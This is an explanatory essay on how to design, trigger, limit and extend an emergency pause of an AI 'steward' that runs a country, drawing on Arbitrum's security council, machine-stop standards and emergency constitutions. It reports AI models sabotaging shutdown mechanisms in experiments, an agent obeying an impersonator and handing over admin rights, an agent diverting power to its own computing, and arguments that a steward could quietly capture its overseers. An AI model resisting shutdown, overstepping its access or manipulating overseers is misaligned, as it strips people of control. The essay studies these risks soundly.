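The nearest working counterpart to a panel of twelve is the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on top of the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of ARB tokens govern the network by vote, but changing its software that way typically takes at least 42 days, which is far too slow when a thief has found a security hole. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* therefore allows nine of the twelve elected council members to change the software immediately in an emergency. The token holders can vote to restrict this power or abolish the council.

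The council can make non-urgent changes without a token holders' vote, but it must still observe the waiting periods that normally follow the vote, which total about 18 days. These delayed changes originally required seven signatures and now require nine, the same as instant changes.

A group that can rewrite software immediately can do great damage if the wrong people control it. Suppose each of twelve members independently has a 10% chance of being compromised through bribery, threats or a stolen key. The table gives the chance that enough members are compromised to act alone, and the chance that enough are compromised to block the rest.

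| Signatures needed | Enough compromised members to act | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | below 0.00001% |
| 3 | 11% | below 0.00001% |
| 7 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 9 | 0.00002% | 2.6% |

The 10% is a guess, and a real attacker might go after several members together. Even so, a power to change things needs more signatures than a power only to stop them. An 11% chance of three hostile members would be intolerable if they could rewrite the steward's goals, but may be bearable if they could only halt the steward for 14 days in a safe state. Requiring nine signatures would almost rule out a hostile takeover, but it would let four members block action, and by the earlier calculation the panel would miss about half of real emergencies. Lido, a cryptocurrency service, has a committee that can pause parts of its software but cannot rewrite them, which is closer to what pause-holders would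 do.

Delay can replace some signatures because it gives other people time to respond to a bad decision. Arbitrum's original rule in effect required two fewer signatures for a change that waited about 18 days. The wait mainly lets users who object withdraw their money before the change takes effect. Token holders could hardly overrule the council in that time, because their own procedure takes 42 days. People governed by a steward can't withdraw from it so easily, so delaying an amendment helps them only if someone can cancel it in the meantime. A pause has to come quickly, which rules out delay as a safeguard, so its low threshold has to be justified by how little the signers can do.

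The council used its emergency power at least three times in 2026. In April, after thieves stole $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, it froze about $71 million of the proceeds. According to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly replaced a piece of Arbitrum's software on Ethereum, moved the funds and restored the original. The notice dates this to 11:26 pm on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had appeared 23 hours earlier, so the freeze must have taken place on the evening of 20 April. Freezing the funds required the power to rewrite software and move money without its holder's consent, which is a good reason to require nine signatures.

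On 30 October the council moved assets stolen from the exchange Binance to a holding address. Binance asked for them back on 5 November. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that the token holders' vote ends on 4 December, with waiting periods and possibly court orders to follow. Reversing a transfer that nine people could make overnight therefore takes more than a month.

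The council also imposed a partial halt, blocking new programs from starting under Stylus, one way to run software on Arbitrum, while existing programs kept running. It did this because attackers were using AI tools to build more sophisticated attacks. Asianet Newsable's *Arbitrum’s ARB Extends Weekly Slide After Security Council Takes Emergency Action* reports that the same action added a safeguard for settling withdrawals, which lets any party halt settlement if the system accepts two contradictory results based on one proof. A one-person trigger is much less open to sabotage when software can check the evidence. A single citizen might likewise have the right to pause part of a steward by showing, for example, that it had issued two incompatible versions of the same official record.

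### Orders from the wrong people

Once three people have signed, whoever operates the switch has to know the signatures are real. In a case Perez describes, an AI agent obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The shutdown was the least harmful of these three actions. A forger gains much less if the channel for pause orders can carry nothing else.

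Arbitrum relies on cryptographic keys, so nobody has to recognise a name or a voice. Members can replace their own keys, but a replacement faces the same waiting periods as a routine software change, so it is hard for a thief to swap in a new key overnight. However, a valid signature doesn't prove that the key's owner signed willingly. Arbitrum DAO also recommends that no more than three members come from one organisation, because four could block a decision. In the example scheme, three people can start a pause, so the corresponding limit would be two.

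Operators will sometimes doubt an order and have no time to check it. An 1898 railway rule book dealt with a similar problem. Crews protected a stalled train by placing detonators, small explosive charges, on the rails behind it. The driver of a following train had to stop when he heard one, and if no further signal came, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Similarly, a steward would obey a doubtful pause order at once and lift the pause if the supposed signers disowned the order. The steward would not obey a doubtful restart order until the signers confirmed it.

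A genuine order to pause achieves nothing if the steward controls the switch. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials with thirteen AI models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Those tests were artificial, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls the AI cannot alter. Conventional software carries out a model's decisions, so people can halt them by revoking passwords, closing accounts or cutting connections.

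In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, the data centre has no link to outside networks, so even the President's order to halt must go through the designated contact inside the project. That keeps hackers from reaching the switch, but if the contact is absent or compromised, nobody else with the authority to pause can use it. A steward would need several such contacts at separate sites, each able to carry out a pause order but not to cancel it.

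## What stops during a pause and what keeps running

The case for a low trigger threshold depends on a pause doing little damage. But a steward might run a country's electricity, food distribution or air defence, and a badly handled pause could then kill more people than the fault that prompted it.

### Simple, sequenced and networked stops

An escalator has what Perez calls a simple stop, but even that comes in two forms, a gradual "glide stop" for ordinary halts and an emergency stop that can throw people off their feet.

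Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials in check. Under US law, a federal court that halts work at a dangerous workplace cannot shut out the workers needed to stop it "in a safe and orderly manner". The order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX likewise let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

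A railway needs a networked stop because a halted train is an obstacle to the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a train stranded on the line had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile to protect it. Crews later got a wire to clip across both rails. The wire makes the signalling system register that section as occupied and turns the signals protecting it to danger.

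Pausing a steward would involve all these difficulties. Instructions it had already sent would still take effect, and each service it stopped running would affect others. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent that allocates energy diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants take days to recover after the agent is halted, and the population has no other supply. The loss of water, at least, is realistic, since a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

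A halted system can also look safe when it is not. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. A paused steward would pose the same danger if its safe state relied on a component that someone following different instructions might switch off.

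Machine-safety standards classify stops by what happens to the power. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* describes three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring the machine to rest, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest but leaves the power available. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, according to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the international standard.

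Category 0 would cut all of a steward's connections immediately. Category 1 might give it six hours to hand over control, which would protect the hospitals but also give a hostile steward time to do damage. Category 2 would leave it running but idle, so people could question it about the incident, but they would have to trust it to stay idle. Under the same standard, resetting an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. The example scheme departs from that rule because its steward goes back to work when the pause lapses.

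### Four depths of pause

So far, a pause has meant a halt to "some or all" of the steward's governing activity. The table divides that range into four depths. Each depth protects against everything the shallower ones do, and more.

| Depth | What the steward still does | Added protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policies | Applies existing rules, using its judgement | Blocks harmful new rules and new powers for itself | Rules fall behind events |
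| No discretionary action | Applies rules that leave it no choice | Prevents favouritism and abuse in individual cases | Backlog of cases that need judgement |
| Essential services only | Runs a fixed list of services, such as power and water | Prevents harm through any function not on the list | Ordinary government stops |
| Full halt | Nothing | Prevents sabotage of essential services | Services fail where no substitute is ready |

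A freeze on new policies is the least disruptive kind of pause, but it leaves existing ones in force. If the steward is cutting off a region's medicines under a rule it made last week, the freeze preserves that rule. To prevent this, the freeze could also suspend everything the steward enacted in the previous 30 days, unless doing so would endanger people.

The steward's discretion is hard to remove because allocating electricity in a heatwave involves constant choices. Someone would have to write a fallback rule in advance, such as cutting every district's supply by the same percentage. On most days the rule would be worse than the steward's judgement, but it would leave the steward no room to punish a district. Regulators sometimes restrict a system in a similar way while keeping it in service. When the US road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas in 2023 over their Autosteer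 feature, the cars stayed on the road and received a software update that added alerts and restrictions.

Limiting the steward to essential services is a reasonable response to a fault in taxation or planning, but a poor one if the steward may be hostile, because it would still control water and power, through which it could do the most harm. Only a full halt addresses that risk, and it requires a complete substitute for the steward: ordinary control software, plants that people can operate by hand, and staff who still know how to run them. Defence is the hardest case, because a rival who learns of the pause would know when to attack. This is a reason to keep human commanders in charge of defence from the start.

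The depths also differ in how people can enforce them. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an AI system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which remove its permissions or access to tools. A full halt is a hard stop. To enforce the other three without relying on the steward to comply, people need soft stops precise enough for a ministry's computers to reject a new regulation from the steward while accepting a routine payment.

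### Whether a deeper pause should need more signatures

The earlier calculation, which found three signatures best, can give a rough estimate of how many a full halt should require. If the false pause in that calculation was a freeze on new policies, and a needless full halt does 50 times as much harm, four signatures are best for a full halt. If also only 1 incident in 1,000 calls for a full halt, instead of 1 in 100, the best number is five.

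However, the emergencies that call for a full halt are probably the worst ones. If missing one also does 50 times as much harm, the best number of signatures falls back to three, or to four at the lower rate of 1 in 1,000. The model therefore supports requiring one or two extra signatures for a full halt, but not a majority of the panel.

The scheme could let any three pause-holders start one of the shallower pauses and require five for a full halt. Requiring five signatures would miss about 1% of real emergencies, but the first three signers could impose a shallower pause while they looked for two more. This arrangement is weakest against a hostile steward, which could use that time to prepare.

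### Who governs in the meantime

Parliamentary systems have long had governments that stay in office without a full mandate. Australia's caretaker conventions apply from the dissolution of the House of Representatives until the election result is clear or a new government takes office. Ministers avoid major policy decisions, significant appointments and large contracts that would bind their successors, while departments carry on with ordinary administration. If a major decision cannot wait, the government usually consults the opposition.

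Such arrangements can last a long time, as in Belgium, which went 541 days without a new federal government in 2010 and 2011. The outgoing cabinet was supposed to handle only current and urgent business, but with parliament's backing it also joined the military intervention in Libya. This suggests that a caretaker can take grave decisions if another body authorises them. In a pause, that body could be the assembly.

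Under a freeze on new policies, the steward itself acts as caretaker. In a full halt somebody else has to take over, most naturally the lower tiers of government, which keep all their other powers in Rost's design. Rost also requires that the body holding an override be capable of using it. This requirement is hard to meet, since people would presumably have appointed the steward to do things they could not do themselves. Human caretakers might manage only to repeat last week's delivery schedules and keep power stations at known settings, which could work for 14 days but is much less likely to work for 194.

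When Congress fails to fund US federal agencies, the law lets unfunded staff keep working only in emergencies "involving the safety of human life or the protection of property". This rule resembles a pause that keeps only essential services running. In the partial shutdown that began in December 2018 and lasted 35 days, about 800,000 employees stayed at home or worked without pay. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in January 2019 that the economy would recover most of the lost output but permanently lose about $3 billion, or 0.02% of annual GDP. During the 43-day shutdown of autumn 2025, it projected a permanent loss of about $11 billion if the closure lasted six weeks.

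These losses are small for an economy of that size, which suggests that a country could afford a short halt to non-essential government. Pausing a steward would probably cost more, because state governments, courts and private utilities kept working through both shutdowns. The 2019 estimate also left out indirect effects, such as businesses being unable to get federal permits, and the office thought these effects were probably growing as the weeks passed. Essential services weakened too. On the last day of that shutdown, a shortage of air traffic controllers delayed flights into New York's LaGuardia airport.

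Some economic harm continues after a halt ends. Perez recounts that after the US banned deepwater drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A company that depended on the steward's decisions might likewise move abroad during a pause and not return.

### Using the pause to seize power

A full halt removes the most capable institution in the country for up to two weeks. If the steward ran payments, policing or air defence, whoever took them over would hold more power than any ordinary minister. Three pause-holders working with a general or a police chief could trigger a pause just to gain that power.

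They would then want to keep the assembly from meeting. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. The accompanying decree banned the activities of the National Assembly, which can constitutionally demand an end to martial law. Soldiers entered its building, but 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to demand that martial law end, which it did about six hours after it began. A steward's assembly should therefore convene automatically when a pause starts, without an invitation from the pause-holders or the caretakers, and should be able to vote from more than one place.

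It would also help to name the caretakers in advance and bar pause-holders from serving among them, so that nobody gains office by signing. The list of essential services needs to be set in advance too, because someone who could write it during the pause might keep surveillance running and switch off the audits. The default restart on day 14 gives plotters a deadline, but only if they cannot access the machines.

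The danger could arise without a plot, because caretakers who enjoyed the work could always find a reason for another 60 days. Rost cites a warning from the philosopher Giorgio Agamben that emergency overrides tend to become normal and to expand.

### Why a steward would obey

A steward might detect such a plot and refuse to stop, and it might be right. But if it obeyed only the pauses it considered sound, the steward would be making the decision, and both thresholds would be advisory. The scheme depends on the steward honouring a pause ordered by three people and a dissolution voted by 225, even when it believes the decision is mistaken.

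*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to let itself be stopped. In its model, a robot is considering an action. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

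Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6 on average, because a human who knows her own interests allows the action only when it is good. The robot therefore does best to leave the switch alone, since it can learn from her choice whether the action is good.

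Human error weakens this reason to wait. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only when e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, waiting is better only when e is below 5%. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of what the human wants has a reason to defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. In their example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a robot will leave the switch working for an imperfectly rational human only if it is uncertain. A superintelligent steward could come to regard everyone it governs as no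 more fit than the toddler to switch it off.

A low trigger threshold makes this problem worse. On the earlier figures, only about a third of three-signature pauses respond to a real emergency. A steward that shared people's fear of missing an emergency would still stop, because a false pause does little harm. But a steward confident in its own reading of the incident would learn almost nothing from three signatures.

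Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, approaches obedience as an engineering puzzle. The aim is an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why these properties are hard to combine:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it.
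- An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now in order to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the greater the costs it will accept.

A steward that planned water supplies 50 years ahead would have to be very patient. It could be paused or dissolved. Even if it did not mind a 14-day pause, it might work against pauses because they can lead to dissolution.

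The theorems hold only under certain conditions, so a designer could look for one that a useful agent might safely violate. Thornley's initial search found none that would clearly be both feasible and helpful to train away. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points to the condition that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about whether it has tampered. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A steward might similarly prefer to keep governing until someone with the authority asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Some current AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that future systems would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

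Another approach is to rank the stop command above everything else. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) start from much the same three requirements as Thornley. As Perez reports, they prove that no finite penalty can make disobedience always unacceptable, so obeying a stop must take absolute priority over the agent's other aims. They add that this works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". If nobody had prepared for the halt, even a perfectly obedient steward would leave the hospitals without power.

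### A veto that nobody can use

People could also lose control of a steward that never disobeys an order. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats the real strength of a veto as the capacity to stop a system multiplied by the likelihood that anyone will use it. A steward with a correctly specified, benevolent goal has no reason to harm the population, but if it is sure of its goal and expects no benefit from correction, it loses from any halt. It can make a halt less likely without hurting anyone, for example by making itself indispensable or influencing the people who hold the veto. The end point is a veto "preserved in form but never exercisable in force".

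On this argument, a small panel is easier to capture than a large body. If the steward's goal is the total welfare of 10 million people, manipulating a few overseers hardly reduces that total. In the example scheme, the steward could disable the trigger by winning over ten of the twelve pause-holders, but it would need 76 assembly members to block a dissolution. One remedy would be to let any 60 assembly members start a pause as well. To prevent a pause, the steward would then have to win over ten pause-holders and 241 assembly members, or 251 people in total.

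Clark's argument does not apply to a steward that is unsure of its goal or expects its overseers to catch its mistakes. It also fails if the steward counts accountable government as part of everyone's welfare, because capturing twelve people would then harm all 10 million. Clark concedes that the argument shows which way the incentive points but not how strong it is.

A steward could become indispensable without trying to. Each year that it ran the water supply well, a few more of the engineers who could run the supply by hand would retire. A full halt would become more disruptive until no pause-holder dared to sign for one, even though the rules had not changed. Regular practice pauses, in which human staff take over one region's water or power for a day, would keep those skills in use and give the pause-holders a measure of the disruption to weigh against the danger of not halting.

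## How long a pause lasts and who can extend it

In the example scheme, three pause-holders can stop the steward for 14 days. After that, only the assembly can keep it halted. The first pause has to last long enough for the assembly's 300 members to reach a decision, but not much longer, because only three people need to authorize it.

### The shortest workable first pause

The minimum length is a sum:

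T = c + i + d + r

Here c is the time it takes to convene the assembly, i the time to inform it, d the time to debate and vote, and r a reserve in case the first vote fails. Suppose members can meet within two days, in person or remotely, investigators need five days for a first report, and debate and voting take two. The first vote then falls on day 9. If it fails, gathering further evidence and voting again takes four more days, for a total of 13. The example scheme's 14 days would leave one day to spare. These durations are guesses. If members took four days to assemble instead of two, the second vote would come a day too late.

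Informing the assembly is the hardest step to shorten, because investigators have to check the facts without relying on the steward. Auditors who already hold independent copies of the steward's records could start on the first day instead of the third or fourth.

The reserve matters because the first extension needs votes from 151 of the 300 members, however many are present. If 60 are absent, that is 63% of those in the room. A storm or a late report could therefore block an extension that most members support, and without time for a second vote the steward would restart by accident.

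A longer first pause would mean more time without the steward after each false alarm. On the earlier figures, with one incident a week, a three-signature panel starts about one false pause a year. The steward would then be absent for two weeks a year if each pause lasts 14 days, or a month if each lasts 30. The assembly could reduce this time by ending a needless pause early. The example scheme has no rule for this yet, but if 151 votes were enough, most false pauses could end around day 9.

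American courts also use a 14-day limit for a similar problem. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the person it restrains, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it for an equal period for good cause, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. Any more lasting restraint requires a preliminary injunction, which the judge cannot grant without notice to the other side. The matching length is a coincidence, since one judge can decide faster than 300 people, but the same principle applies to the steward. One side's evidence can justify a short halt, while a longer one should wait until somebody has argued the steward's case. Lido's committee, too, can impose only a pause of preset length.

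### Ackerman's escalator

The example scheme takes its rising majorities from *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), a Yale law professor's proposal for governing after terrorist attacks. Ackerman would let the executive use emergency powers alone only until the legislature can consider the matter, which means one week if the legislature is in session and at most two if it is not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months, and each further two-month extension would need a larger majority than the last, up to 80%.

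| Stage | Ackerman | Example scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Executive alone, 1–2 weeks | 3 of 12 pause-holders, 14 days |
| First extension | Simple majority, 2–3 months | 151 of 300, 60 days |
| Second extension | 60%, 2 months | 180 of 300, 60 days |
| Third extension | 70%, 2 months | 210 of 300, 60 days |
| Later extensions | 80%, 2 months each, without limit | None |
| New emergency after expiry | Required majority falls one step every 2 months | No rule yet |

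Without the rule in the last row, a government that failed to win 80% could let the emergency lapse and declare a new one the next day by simple majority. Under Ackerman's rule, the new emergency would also need 80%, with the threshold falling to 70% after two months, 60% after four and a simple majority after six.

Ackerman feared that emergency rule would come to seem normal. A vote every two months shows that it is temporary and makes politicians and the press ask again whether it is necessary. He thought simple majorities would not be enough, because repeated routine approvals would weaken the sense that such powers are for extraordinary crises. The harm also grows with time, since being detained for six months without the usual evidence disrupts a life far more than being detained for a week. Once renewal requires 80% of the vote, everyone can see that the emergency will end unless the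 attacks continue.

Ackerman also expected the later votes to affect behaviour before they were held. A president who will need the opposition's support in four months has a reason to use the powers sparingly now. The governing party finds it harder to campaign as the country's only protector when the emergency depends on its opponents' votes. Legislators can support the emergency just after an attack, when it would pass anyway, and later cite those votes as political cover when they decide it has gone on long enough. In Ackerman's illustration, the emergency ends on a vote of 79 to 21.

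South Africa had already adopted a simpler version. Its parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it for up to three months by simple majority, but every further extension takes 60%. Ackerman called it the first escalator in any constitution and pointed out its weakness. The African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without other parties' votes. If the steward's opponents held 200 of the 300 seats in an assembly, they could likewise keep renewing a pause on their own if the threshold rose to 60%, but not if it rose to 70%.

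An escalator gives the government a stronger motive to hide its mistakes, since bad news could lose it votes it needs. To counter this, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for each chair, and the governing party would pick the one it found least objectionable. The committees would have immediate access to all documents, decide how much to publish, and report to the legislature before every extension, in secret session if necessary. After the emergency, another opposition-led inquiry would publish its findings within a year.

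During a pause, the information is split between two sides, whereas this arrangement assumes that one side holds all of it. The caretakers know what losses the halt is causing, and the steward's logs show what it did before the halt. Members who opposed the last extension should therefore be able to inspect the caretakers' records, and members who supported it should be able to inspect the logs.

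### The case against escalators

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, rejected Ackerman's whole approach. They doubted that repeated votes would lead people to reconsider calmly. Drawing on Cass Sunstein's work on group decisions, they argued that people may suppress their views when many others disagree, and that like-minded groups become more extreme in their existing beliefs. Repeated deliberation and supermajority rules may both make this worse, so each renewal could entrench existing divisions and draw the undecided into them. Tribe and Gudridge conceded that nobody could know this in advance, and by their account Ackerman replied that such findings fit juries better than legislatures.

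If they are right, an escalator turns into a fixed time limit. Suppose 65% of the assembly, or 195 members, supports the pause and nobody changes sides. The first two extensions pass and the third fails, so the steward returns on day 134 whatever the inquiry has found.

Tribe and Gudridge also objected that terrorists could learn from published deadlines "exactly how long to wait" before the emergency powers end. The problem is more serious with a steward, because one that had concealed a fault or a plan would know it had to behave well only until day 194, the latest it could be back at work. The deadlines should still be published so that the public can hold the caretakers to them. Each extension should instead depend on what investigators find in the system and its records, with little weight given to the steward's conduct during the pause.

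A built-in expiry date can reassure people too much. Tribe and Gudridge thought that sunset clauses lead the public to forgive encroachments just when it should be most watchful, and that emergency measures spread into ordinary life whatever the statute provides. They added that hundreds of days is not a short time. If a steward were paused for the full length once every five years, it would be off for about a tenth of the time, and the caretakers would be a regular part of the government.

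### When the exception is a missing governor

Ackerman's escalator restrains people who have gained power, and citizens regain their ordinary liberties when the emergency lapses. A pause that lapses instead restores the powers of the most powerful institution in the country. In his design, a little over a fifth of the legislature can end detention without trial, while in the example scheme 91 of 300 members can return a steward to office against the wishes of the other 209.

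Some of his reasons still apply after this reversal. The harm from a halt probably grows with time, as the harm from detention does. The caretakers have gained power, and requiring larger majorities over time restrains them as it would restrain a president. Pause-holders who know that the assembly will need 60% by day 74 also have a reason to sign only when they can defend the decision.

The worry about normalisation applies less well to a pause. Getting used to detention without trial is a loss for a country, but a country that gets used to running its own water supply may learn that it needs the steward less than it thought. The minority veto is also harder to justify. Ackerman wanted to protect the groups that a frightened majority was likely to lock up. During a pause, the group at risk could be a region that depends on the steward's deliveries or one that the steward was mistreating,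 and the veto protects the first at the expense of the second.

This favours an escalator whose thresholds rise less steeply than Ackerman's. In the earlier model, an average of 210 of the 300 members would vote to continue a justified pause. An extension that requires 180 votes would then fail in about one in 10,000 real emergencies, while one that requires 210 would fail in 47% of them. Lowering the last step to 65%, or 195 votes, would cut the failure rate to about 3%.

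### How well time limits have held

The Roman dictatorship is the classic example of a successful limit on emergency power. In a crisis the Senate could ask the consuls, the Republic's two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator with sweeping military and police powers. A consul could not appoint himself, and the dictator's term ended after six months and could not be renewed. The dictator also depended on the Senate for money, which must have made it harder to stay on. By Ackerman's account, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none overstayed or named another dictator at the end of his term. Sulla and Julius Caesar later held the title without the six-month limit. In a pause, the caretaker corresponds to the dictator, and barring pause-holders from that job copies the rule against self-appointment.

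Poland's constitution also sets a fixed maximum. The president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days on the advice of the Council of Ministers. The Sejm, the more powerful chamber of parliament, can annul it at any time or extend it once, by up to 60 days. The emergency must end after 150 days, even if the danger remains. Ackerman thought this a serious flaw, because a government still facing a real danger would be tempted to break the law. Poland also forbids changes to the constitution during an emergency. A similar ban would stop the example scheme's assembly from voting on an amendment or a dissolution while the steward is halted.

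Under the example scheme, the steward resumes on day 194 even if all 300 members want it to stay off, which is the flaw Ackerman criticised. If the scheme copied his 80% step, another 60 days of pause would take 240 votes while dissolution would take 225, so members who only wanted more time might find it easier to end the mandate. Allowing further extensions at 75% would avoid both problems. This would give 225 members little new power, because they can already dissolve the steward. It would also keep the steward halted between two dissolution votes when the first comes too late for the ordinary extensions to cover the gap.

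In the United States, the one-year limit on national emergencies now does little to constrain the president. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 18* (2020) reports that the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency by proclamation, which activates powers in more than 120 provisions of law. The declaration expires after a year, but the president can renew it alone, as often as he likes. Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the president's signature, but the Supreme Court held such resolutions unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now has to pass a bill that the president will sign or override his veto with two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

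Presidents now renew emergencies routinely. In 2024, the emergency of September 2001 was continued for another year on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues", according to the notice reproduced by the legal database CounselStack. The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter blocked Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. It was renewed again in November 2025 and is still in effect, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

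About 50 such emergencies are probably in force today, though the counts conflict. Aftergood (2019), in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, reported that Congress's research service counted 30 in February 2019, and Little (2025) put the number at around 40 in January 2025. Surf Wiki's *List of national emergencies in the United States* gives 51 for July 2025, but its totals of 90 declared and 42 expired would leave 48. The number has probably not fallen much since, because Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, describes President Trump's use of emergency powers as exceeding his predecessors'. Most of these declarations support foreign sanctions, and Just Security found "remarkably little abuse" before Trump's first term. They are therefore better evidence that easy renewal makes emergencies permanent than that permanent emergencies lead to tyranny.

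The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that Just Security supports, would restore the limit by ending every declared emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and by requiring approval for each yearly renewal. It would exempt most sanctions. The 1983 ruling struck down a check that Congress had kept on a power it gave the president, but left the power in place. To avoid the same result, a steward's mandate could provide that nobody can extend a pause if the assembly loses its right to refuse an extension.

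Requiring a legislature to approve renewals limits an emergency only if the legislature sometimes refuses. Johnson, in *Permanent Emergency*, recounts how France declared a 12-day emergency after the 2015 terrorist attacks and kept renewing it for two years. Just before it expired in 2017, parliament wrote several of its measures into permanent law, much as Tribe and Gudridge would have predicted. Israel has been in a declared emergency since 1948. Each declaration lasts at most a year, but a simple majority of the Knesset can renew it indefinitely. Neither country requires a larger majority for each successive renewal, so these cases don't show whether Ackerman's escalator would have ended the emergency sooner.

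The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* that about 90% of countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions. Far fewer limit an emergency to a set period and let the legislature decide on extensions, though the share that do rose from just under 19% in 1979 to 35.9% in 2017.

Governments often break these rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified about one in seven emergency declarations as unlawful (115 of 853). Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. The approval rule may not have caused the breaches, but each added requirement is another that a hurried government can skip. During the pandemic, however, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026),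 in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of them.

All these cases concern people who held on to exceptional powers, so they are more relevant to the caretakers than to the steward. If about one emergency declaration in seven is unlawful, a deadline that relies on the caretakers' good faith is not safe. Software could enforce the deadline by restoring the steward's access automatically on day 14. But if investigators found on day 13 that the steward was dangerous, and the assembly could not vote in time, the software would still restore its access.

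### When the clock runs out

In the example scheme, the steward resumes if a deadline passes without enough votes. It could instead stay off until the assembly votes to restart it. Mandates that lapse unless somebody renews them involve the same choice, but over years instead of days. Germany's constitution uses the second default for its most serious emergency, the "state of defence". As Ackerman describes it, starting one requires two-thirds of the Bundestag and the consent of the second chamber, and it continues until majorities in both chambers vote to end it.

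The table compares the two defaults, assuming that a restart would take 151 votes.

| Situation at the deadline | Steward resumes by default | Steward stays off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Day 14: the assembly cannot meet | Resumes | Stays off |
| Day 14: 140 for the pause, 100 against, 60 absent | Resumes | Stays off |
| Day 14: 120 for the pause, 180 against | Resumes | Resumes |
| Day 134: 200 for the pause, 100 against | Resumes | Stays off |
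| Day 134: 220 for the pause, 80 against | Halted until day 194 | Stays off |

Restarting the steward automatically when a pause expires makes premature restarts more likely, because a member who misses the vote to extend the pause has the same effect as one who votes against it. Anyone who can delay the investigators or keep the assembly from meeting can therefore bring the steward back.

If the steward stays off by default, neglect could in effect end its mandate. Members who would never vote to end it might let a pause continue for years, and 150 absences would be enough to block a restart. The caretakers would keep their jobs as long as the assembly failed to act, so they would gain from obstructing it.

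The harm estimates that justified the low trigger threshold also weigh against automatic resumption. Under those estimates, a missed emergency is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless 14-day halt. If harm rises in proportion to time, a needless 60-day extension does about 4.3 times as much harm as the first 14 days. Restarting is then better only if the chance that the danger persists is below about 1 in 2,300. If people depend so heavily on the steward that the extension does 1,000 times as much harm as the first 14 days, that limit rises to 1 in 11. Both results depend on a mistaken restart being as harmful as a missed emergency. It may be less harmful, since three pause-holders could halt the steward again if the fault becomes apparent in time and the rules allow a second pause.

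How likely the danger is to persist depends on why the vote failed. If members judge independently and have good information, at least 151 of them would almost certainly vote for the pause on day 14 in a real emergency, so a well-attended vote against it is a sound reason to restart. An assembly that never met provides no evidence either way. If 200 of the 300 members still want the steward off on day 134, most of the people who have examined the case think the steward is dangerous.

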